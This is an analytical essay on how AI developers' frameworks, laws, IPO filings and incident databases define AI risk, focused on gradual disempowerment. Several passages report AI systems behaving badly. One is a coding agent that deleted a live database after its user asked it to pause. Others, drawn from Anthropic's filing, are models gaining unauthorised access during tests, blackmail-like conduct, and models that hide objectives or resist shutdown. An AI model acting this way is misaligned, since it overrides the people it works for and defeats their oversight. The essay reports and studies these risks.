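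OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 and said it would address it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI (2026) then published a separate document explaining how its practices meet legal requirements, which covers harmful manipulation, cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice names the same four risks, so OpenAI probably included manipulation because of the law.

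Company frameworks have also influenced laws. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's, New York's and the EU's rules. If the first few companies left out a risk, later laws could therefore leave it out too, as could the documents that companies write to comply with those laws. However, the companies revise their frameworks often, so adding a category would not be difficult in itself. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023.

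### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Of Anthropic's four thresholds, only the one for automated research measures how far AI has replaced people, and those people are the company's own researchers. A developer reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automating the research.

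For the second, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate. In its example, developers in a normal year use 3 times more computing power and their algorithms become 3 times more efficient, which together have the same effect as 9 times more computing power. Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

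On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in an amended securities filing that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

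METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Using the private version of Anthropic's risk report, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

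Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the November decision. Anthropic didn't name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster.

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. It plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. It also plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain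 circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The threshold is a poor measure of gradual disempowerment, even though replacing every researcher at a company would resemble what happened to the bank's loan officers. Anthropic tracks automated research because very fast progress could lead to new weapons or upset the balance of power between countries. Slower change can fall outside the second route, since Anthropic clarified in July that a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

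### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's public constitution, OpenAI's Model Spec and Microsoft's draft code of conduct. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that Microsoft's draft code for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and expected a revised version to guide development from 2027.

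This ranking covers what a model should put first, so Microsoft can't use it to decide which social changes to watch. It would help in a case like that of the coding agent that deleted a live database after its user had asked it to pause. It would help the bank much less, because the bank's lending system already follows every instruction.

### What the laws count as a catastrophe

Three legal texts matter most for developers of frontier models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 2027.

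The table shows the definition that New York legislators passed in June 2025. Amendments in 2026 replaced it with one modelled on California's.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
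| Must it be a single incident? | No | Yes | Not stated |
| How AI must be involved | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control | Weapons of mass destruction, or conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it |

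Anthropic keeps its own broader wording in its main policy instead of using the definition in California's SB 53, which it addresses in a separate document. OpenAI does much the same with its document on legal requirements. A company can therefore have a list of risks that a court could hold it to, separate from the list it chose itself.

The EU code is the most open-ended of the three. Every company that signs it must assess four "systemic risks" (an EU legal term): weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code suggests a wide range of areas to consider, including economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. A company that considers these areas could easily identify gradual disempowerment as a risk.

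A developer could reasonably conclude that the gradual loss of human influence lies outside the code, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a bank can replace its loan officers with quite ordinary AI. The code's list of features that make a risk more likely to be systemic gives mixed guidance. It includes speed, which counts against including a slow harm, but also knock-on effects and difficulty of reversal, which count in favour.

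### Slow harms and the single-incident test

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion from a payment network over one weekend. That meets California's definition because the loss is large enough, the conduct would be theft if a person had done it, and one incident caused all the damage.

Now suppose that criminals use cloned voices to take $4,000 from each of 500,000 people over a year. The losses come to $2 billion, which is considerably more. But California's definition excludes these frauds because each one is separate and people planned and directed them.

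Gradual disempowerment fails the test even more clearly. If every bank in the state automated its lending over 15 years, and worse terms cost 2 million customers $2,000 each, the total would be $4 billion, four times California's threshold. But no single incident would have caused the loss, paying a higher interest rate probably isn't damage to property, and the lending models wouldn't have helped with weapons, committed crimes or evaded control. If people eventually lost so much influence that 10,000 a year died because they couldn't afford food or heating, the harm still wouldn't qualify, because no single incident would account for more than 50 of the deaths.

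New York's original wording had no single-incident rule, so a prosecutor might have tried to add up many small harms. But the prosecutor would still have had to show that a weapon or something like a crime was involved, and automating a loan department, for example, is legal.

The definitions therefore distinguish harms more by whether they are concentrated or diffuse than by how soon they would occur. Voice-cloning fraud already happens, but SB 53's catastrophe rules don't cover it. Police and courts can at least deal with fraud, whereas a slow loss of human influence has no such institutions to address it.

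### For and against a narrow definition

Narrow definitions are much easier to enforce, because a company facing a fine needs to know in advance what the law requires. It can test whether a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent and train the model to refuse, but it has no comparable test for whether the model is making a legislature less dependent on voters, and no obvious safeguard if it is. Refusing to serve banks, for example, would send them to another supplier.

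Responsibility would also be hard to assign. If ten developers supply models to 5,000 banks, each developer can argue that its contribution made almost no difference because the banks would have automated anyway. Google already allows for similar reasoning about misuse. It may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and less well protected. An investigator can at least ask which model an attacker used to make a weapon, but can't trace harm from thousands of separate business decisions in the same way.

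Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026 and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize", even though this research happens inside the company, where staff can measure it directly. A threshold for human influence over an entire society would surely be harder to define.

But the same experience also weakens the case for tracking only a narrow set of risks. Anthropic relied partly on a forecast, which outsiders can't check, when it decided that it had met its threshold. If a developer can act on an uncertain forecast about its own research, uncertainty alone is a poor reason to exclude a social risk.

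A stronger objection is that SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. Proving who caused a harm matters far less when a company only has to publish what it knows than when a court awards damages. A legislature could ask developers how much of their business comes from customers who are replacing human decision-makers, or ask banks whether they could still lend without AI. Neither question requires proof that society is heading for disempowerment. The answers might be vague at first, and companies would complain about the paperwork, but a regulator could compare the answers from year to year.

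Waiting for an incident before regulating is also a particularly bad rule for the long-run loss of human influence, which might never produce one. A government can tighten its rules after a cyberattack, but AI can take over a bank's lending decisions as its loan officers retire, without any incident that would prompt new rules.

On balance, the narrow definitions are sensible for deciding when to penalise a developer but a poor guide to what governments should monitor. A risk's absence from SB 53 is not a judgment that the risk is small. Banking supervisors, labour ministries and competition authorities are better placed than AI developers to track a loss of human influence because they can see how organisations use the models, but somebody would have to give them the task.

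### What governments put first

Governments' stated priorities mostly follow the same list, with loss of control now near the top. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 put winning the global competition in AI first, and called for evaluating frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

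On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and uses of AI that benefit people.

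Burnham was responding to developments inside AI companies. The MP Liam Byrne opened the exchange in Parliament by asking about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham answered by quoting a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which had evidence that using AI to build the next models was speeding up development but thought it highly uncertain how far this would go. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham also told MPs of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

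In this debate, control mainly means being able to direct an AI system and stop it from building its successors unsupervised. The principle that humans must always keep control could also be read to include keeping enough trained people to run a bank or a ministry without AI, but negotiators would have to write that requirement into the compact's rules on human oversight. Otherwise, a ministry could comply by giving one official the power to switch off a system that nobody else knew how to replace.

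## What AI companies tell investors

AI companies that sell shares to the public must also publish a list of risks for potential investors. Each item on the list, called a risk factor, describes something that could harm the company's business or its investors. In the United States, the list is part of Form S-1, a registration statement that the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed a Form S-1 ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

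This filing covers more kinds of harm, including job losses and the concentration of power, than Anthropic's safety policy does. But a harm belongs in the filing because it could cost investors money, and investors might profit from a gradual loss of human influence.

### What matters to an investor

SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and magnitude. This test resembles the expected-harm rule, except that it counts only harm to the company.

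That exception can completely change the order of the risks. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion faces three harms next year. Its service might fail for several days. A terrorist might use its model in an attack that does $10 trillion of damage. Banks will certainly use its model to replace loan officers, which will cost borrowers $4 billion in worse terms and earn the company $300 million in fees.

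| Harm | Chance | Expected loss to the public | Expected effect on shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service failure | 20% | $0.6 billion | Loss of $0.4 billion |
| Terrorist attack | 0.1% | $10 billion | Loss of up to $0.5 billion |
| Automated lending | 100% | $4 billion | Gain of $0.3 billion |

The terrorist attack would harm the public most, followed by automated lending and then, far behind, the service failure. The service failure would be nearly as bad for shareholders as the attack, while automated lending would benefit them.

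The attack looks so mild to shareholders because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. A $1 trillion disaster and a $100 trillion disaster would each cost this company's owners at most $500 billion, and the rest would fall on victims, insurers and governments. Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

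Human extinction is an odd case under this test. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question in a satirical list of risk factors for an AI company. If everyone died, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would government bonds, cash and everything else an investor might have bought instead. The chance of extinction is therefore no financial reason to prefer bonds to the shares, although a high enough chance would be a reason to stop saving. Fear of extinction probably matters more to the share price, because it can lead to lawsuits and new laws that shareholders would have to pay for in their lifetimes.

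### The size of Anthropic's list

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They took up 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

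Those numbers are easy to over-interpret. Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, so its filing is a poor guide to what a company would write today. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words in a far more recent filing, though hardly anyone thinks quantum computers might cause human extinction. Much of the length probably comes from how lawyers now write these documents and how complicated the business is.

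OpenAI's filing would be the most useful comparison, but it isn't public. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that SpaceX had listed its shares in June, that OpenAI had also filed a draft confidentially, and that OpenAI's IPO was now expected in 2027.

Much of Anthropic's list of risks would apply to any large technology company. Anthropic might fail to keep important staff, lose its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, or buy too much or too little computing power. Mills reports that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls.

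### The AI risks on the list

The table sorts the main AI risks that journalists and commentators have reported from the filing. The last column is partly inference, because Anthropic often warns only that a problem could "adversely affect" its business.

| Kind of risk | What Anthropic warns of | How it could cost investors |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Flaws that pass from one model to the next; safeguards that are incomplete or out of date | Weaker products, delayed releases, lost customers |
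| Misuse | Chemical and biological weapons; malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure | Lawsuits, damaged reputation, uninsured losses |
| Loss of control | Models that hide their objectives, resist being shut down or act outside their intended controls | New regulation, public backlash, compromised research |
| Loss of human influence | Concentration of power and wealth; job displacement; a passing mention of overreliance | Political opposition, new taxes or rules |

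ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. This misuse risk involves products on sale or in testing now, so an investor can take it seriously without having any view about the distant future.

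Several of the warnings about control concern how fast AI could advance. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it may not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Anthropic adds that if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, it might be unable to assess or reduce the resulting risks adequately.

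The clearest reference to a loss of human influence is a sentence that Nolan quotes from a passage mostly about misuse. In it, Anthropic warns that widely used AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", eroding trust, harming society and destabilising the geopolitical order. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy covers this risk. The warning fits a future in which a few owners of AI end up in charge, but not the one that most worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which institutions stop serving people and no person is in charge.

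Job displacement and overreliance are also parts of the same theory. As in the MIT classification, a reader would have to combine the parts to see a single risk, and investors have little reason to do that.

### Whose dependence counts as a risk

Anthropic describes its own growing dependence on AI. Nolan quotes it as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". If those models were misaligned, they could undermine the research, put weaknesses into Anthropic's systems or corrupt the training of later models. Anthropic also warns, according to Nolan, that it could lose visibility into its own operations. Mills reports a related warning that AI could come to do so much unsupervised work that human reviewers couldn't keep up.

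This is quite close to the bank with no loan officers. People at Anthropic still choose the research projects, much as the bank's managers chose the lending system, but they might gradually lose the ability to check the work. Anthropic writes, in a passage Carpenter quotes, that a flaw in today's models could also carry over into the next ones and compound "across successive versions".

Dependence has the opposite financial effect when the dependent organisation is a customer. Ortutay reports that Anthropic gets much of its revenue through a few customers and distributors, and that it warns of the damage if even one big customer cut back. According to Mills, customers can reduce their use fairly quickly, while Anthropic must still pay for its computers. So a bank that could no longer function without Claude, Anthropic's AI system, would be a more dependable source of income, and a smaller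 financial risk, than a bank that keeps enough loan officers to do without it.

This is normal, and a company that sells payroll software would say much the same about its customers. But it means companies can't be expected to warn about society's growing dependence on AI in their risk factor sections, unless that dependence might provoke a reaction.

Investors have to worry about how the public and regulators react. Anthropic lists public opposition to data centres as a risk, along with the rules and charges that regulators might impose in response. By the same logic, a law requiring banks to keep some human loan officers would be a risk factor, even if it was the cheapest way to stop people from losing influence. The strikes and protests that Jedlička discusses, which might slow gradual disempowerment, would also appear as threats to revenue. Anyone who used investor filings to rank social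 risks could therefore easily count remedies as risks.

Some investors have reason to care about the whole economy. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose money if automation left people too poor to buy what most of those companies sell. But an S-1 covers an investment in one company, so the fund would have to work out the effect on its other holdings itself.

### What the shares would let people control

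The filing also bears on an economic objection to gradual disempowerment, that people will keep their influence because they will own the AI companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the voting structure after the sale. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the board. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but the founders could outvote all those shareholders combined on most matters.

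Buying the shares would therefore give people a claim on Anthropic's profits but very little say in what it does. This is some evidence that widespread ownership of AI companies wouldn't by itself preserve widespread influence. It isn't evidence of people losing control to AI, because control would remain with human founders and trustees.

The arrangement might protect the public better than ordinary shareholder control would. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Shareholders who wanted faster growth couldn't vote to remove that purpose if the founders objected. But how much this protects the public depends on a small group of people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic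 Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

### Whether companies believe what they disclose

One could read the filing as a statement of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Before the filing, The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argued that existential risk had been easy for Anthropic to talk about because doing so set the company apart from competitors. An S-1 is different because officers and directors sign it, and under US securities law investors can sue the company and the signers if it contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact it should have included.

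The same liability supports a more cynical reading, in which lawyers list everything that could go wrong so that no shareholder can later complain that they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Companies have good reason to include a risk, since it takes only a paragraph and leaving it out can be very expensive. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly "repetitious boilerplate", though he thinks parts of them matter.

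Anthropic's famous sentence about extinction fits the cynical reading better than the headlines suggest. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", so Anthropic reports the concerns without saying that its leaders share them. The concerns apply only to "sufficiently advanced" systems whose developers fail to use appropriate safeguards. The sentence includes no probability.

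Anthropic's own staff have been much blunter than its IPO filing. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at above 10%. The State of AI quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing to sound like a normal company.

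If a reader thinks it's 50% likely that Anthropic's leaders believe AI could kill everyone, reading the warning should raise that estimate only to about 59%. This assumes that leaders who believed it would certainly include the warning, and that leaders who didn't would include it 70% of the time, on legal advice.

The 70% is a guess, and it would be far too high for most companies. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in an IPO filing, so lawyers evidently don't routinely list extinction as a risk. But Amodei, unlike most chief executives, had publicly estimated the odds, so leaving extinction out of the S-1 would have been a legal risk, whatever Anthropic's other leaders thought. Investors who want to know what Anthropic's leaders believe would learn more from what those leaders said before the lawyers were involved.

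Specific disclosures are better evidence than general warnings, particularly when they concern things that have already happened. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Anthropic may have had legal reasons to include this. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for presenting data security problems as only possible when it had already found one, and Anthropic's lawyers presumably know the case. The disclosures are useful to investors whatever the motive.

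This way of writing favours harms that happen as distinct events. A company can report that a model broke into a computer system on a particular day, but there may be no particular day when a customer became unable to work without AI. The company might not even know it had happened, since a bank, for example, would have no reason to tell its AI supplier how many loan officers it had left.

The filing isn't a good source for ranking risks under either reading. SEC rules don't require companies to estimate the probability of each risk, and a company can spend several pages on a risk because it is complicated rather than likely. Omissions are also hard to interpret. A company might leave out gradual disempowerment because it finds the theory implausible, expects the effects to be too distant to matter to shareholders, or expects to profit.

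### A list for everyone else

Four days after the filing, Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticized Anthropic for describing AI's risks to its shareholders but not the risks its products pose to everyone else. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that the filing mentions job displacement, rogue agents and concentrated power, but it presents them as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing also lists the company's public statements about AI risk as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation".

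This is a fair description of the filing, and Chakravorti acknowledges that a prospectus exists to tell investors what could go wrong for them. The more interesting complaint is about the people who supervise AI. Chakravorti found that the 69,800-word filing mentions overreliance once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling (people losing abilities they no longer practise). Counting words can miss a subject that appears under another name, and Anthropic does acknowledge that human oversight can fail under pressure to raise productivity. Still, one passing mention is very little for something that happens at so many of Anthropic's customers.

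Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's reports describe effort rather than results. The new document could draw on the Register of AI Risks & Remedies, whose 103 entries Chakravorti compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. The register ranks risks by severity and records who was harmed and whether a remedy is ready.

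Chakravorti's examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who relied too much on an algorithm and lost some skill, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic content. All three suffered serious harm, but their cases are an awkward basis for a demand on Anthropic in particular, because the Dutch algorithm belonged to the government and the Kenyan worker was labelling material for OpenAI. An industry-wide register seems a better place for these cases than one company's report.

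The register is also biased toward harms people have already suffered, because Chakravorti draws it from investigations, court cases, news reports and technical reports. A document built on it would give the public's losses the attention that investors' losses get now, but it would still rank documented harms above a slow change that nobody has investigated.

Chakravorti's questions about oversight are more useful than the register for spotting gradual disempowerment. A Public Risk Statement would have to cover who checks the AI, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A bank might truthfully report that it has forty loan officers who reject one in ten of the AI's recommendations, and five years later that it has three who reject almost none. Either answer would look acceptable alone, so Anthropic would need to ask the same customers the same questions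 every year and publish the answers side by side.

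## What incident records and misuse reports count, and what they miss

Companies rarely report AI harms themselves. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched incidents from three public databases with the US securities filings of the companies involved. Of the 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed both before and after the event, the companies reported fewer than 2%.

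Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether the companies had ever warned investors about that type of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of "social system harms", meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors about the first type of harm but not the second.

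Anyone who wants to know what harm AI has already done therefore has to rely mostly on records that outsiders compile from the news.

### How an incident enters a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of incidents whose numbering had passed 1,800 by November 2026. An entry usually starts with a published source, such as a news article or a court filing. An editor then decides whether the source describes an incident, which the AIID defines as a case where an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment.

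*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to ask. The table applies them to the finance director's cloned voice and to the bank that doesn't replace its retiring loan officers.

| Question | Cloned-voice fraud | Bank without loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Yes, a transfer on a known date | No, only retirements over ten years |
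| Is an AI system identifiable? | Yes, even if nobody knows which model | Yes |
| Did AI help cause the harm? | Yes | Probably |
| Is there harm or a credible near miss? | Yes, a $200,000 loss | Not obviously |
| Is the evidence adequate? | Yes, if a newspaper or court describes the case | Probably not, since nobody has a reason to report it |

The fraud would count even if a bank employee had stopped the transfer in time. The bank's gradual change fails the first question, because Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a general risk, trend or criticism isn't enough.

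If the bank's system wrongly refused somebody a mortgage and a newspaper covered it, an editor could record the refusal as an incident. But the editor would probably file it under discrimination or system failure, and a reader might never learn that nobody at the bank could overrule the decision.

Editors can file a concern as an "issue" if the harm has yet to occur or be detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because the definition of an incident was, in their word, "eventy". The incident counts that people quote don't include issues.

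*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes incidents that harm society as among the most pressing to identify and the hardest to analyse. One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and an editor could reasonably create one entry for the whole scandal or one for every family. Still, the scandal had identifiable victims and official accusations, which gradual disempowerment may never have.

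The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor with a slightly wider scope. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* allows a hazard to be a "circumstance" as well as an event, if it could plausibly lead to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A country's dependence on AI lending might qualify, but the monitor works from news reports, so a journalist would have to write about it first.

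### What the MIT tracker shows

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the AIID's incidents into the same seven domains and 24 subdomains that Slattery and colleagues used for risks. In the latest version, the largest domain is malicious actors, followed by AI system safety, failures and limitations. About half of the incidents were intentional, and only 2% happened before the system went into use. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was generating deepfake video.

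In an earlier version, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and system failures for 22%. Among incidents from 2025, the share involving malicious actors was 57%. Of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

Those 329 include more than financial crimes, because the subdomain also covers plagiarism and the creation of humiliating or sexual images. A pupil who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate is counted alongside a criminal who clones a finance director's voice.

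The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by AI's lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of these failures could still have risen. If they went from 100 out of 200 incidents to 120 out of 400, their share would drop from 50% to 30%.

Very few recorded incidents fall into the categories closest to a loss of human influence. In an older set of classifications on the AI Incident Database, 40 of 988 incidents, or about 4%, fell under human-computer interaction or socioeconomic harm. Those two domains contain four of the five subdomains that cover parts of gradual disempowerment. The tracker has at times shown no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year.

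The sorting of incidents is fairly rough. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a level usually described as "fair". The best language models did at least as well as the two people, but that isn't a high standard when the two often disagreed, and ten incidents is a very small sample. The counts by domain are probably more trustworthy than the severity ratings.

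### Why more reports may not mean more harm

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a raw incident count mixes how often AI harms people, how many people are exposed to it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm.

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users, harms 1 in 10,000 of them, and a tenth of those cases reach the news. That produces 10 reports. A year later it has 3 million users, harms 1 in 20,000, and a fifth of cases reach the news because journalists are now more interested. That produces 30 reports. Reports have tripled and the number of people harmed has risen by half, even though each user's risk has halved.

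A single entry can represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries described 2 instances for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of the 2025 entries were individual cases or safety tests, and the high total came from a few that described whole groups of users.

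Editors' choices also affect the numbers. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a large cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated media around the country's election had prompted a search back through local coverage. The cluster reflects that search rather than a sudden rise in AI harm in Kosovo. Atherton groups 27 of the 148 under scams and impersonation and 5 under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, but warns against treating the groups as measures of frequency.

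Press coverage changes as people get used to AI. The first bank to approve mortgages without a human loan officer might make the national news, but the 500th probably wouldn't be reported even locally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that public attention inflates the AIID's counts, while routine incidents get less coverage over time. It suggests that underreporting is probably by far the larger effect.

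Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a discrete event to report. Atherton and McGregor similarly warn that the AIID may underrepresent harms "unfolding as ordinary administration", a description that fits a bank whose staff retire one at a time.

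Fraud is surely undercounted too, since many victims are too embarrassed to come forward, but researchers can correct for that by surveying people about their losses and comparing the answers with the records. They can't make an equivalent correction for gradual disempowerment, because the rules for what counts as an incident exclude it. Its near-absence from incident records is therefore almost no evidence about how likely or serious it is.

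### What developers warn about

Incident records can also show whether developers worry about the harms that occur. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. It used a language model to extract the risks developers mentioned, then compared them with 967 risks from an earlier edition of the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AIID.

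Most developers wrote nothing useful about risks. Only 64,116 cards had a section on them, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer hadn't filled in the template. After removing copies and near-copies, Rao and colleagues were left with 2,863 distinct risks from 2,672 cards.

The developers who did describe risks focused on bias and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% of mentions, compared with 24% of incidents). The table shows four of the other categories.

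| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use, but the evidence is much stronger for developers. Malicious use makes up 17% of the ideas in researchers' published frameworks, which isn't far below its 22% share of events in the news, particularly since the two percentages measure different things. Rao and colleagues also counted duplicate text in the developers' figures for this comparison, so a warning that thousands of people copied from one popular model card counts thousands of times.

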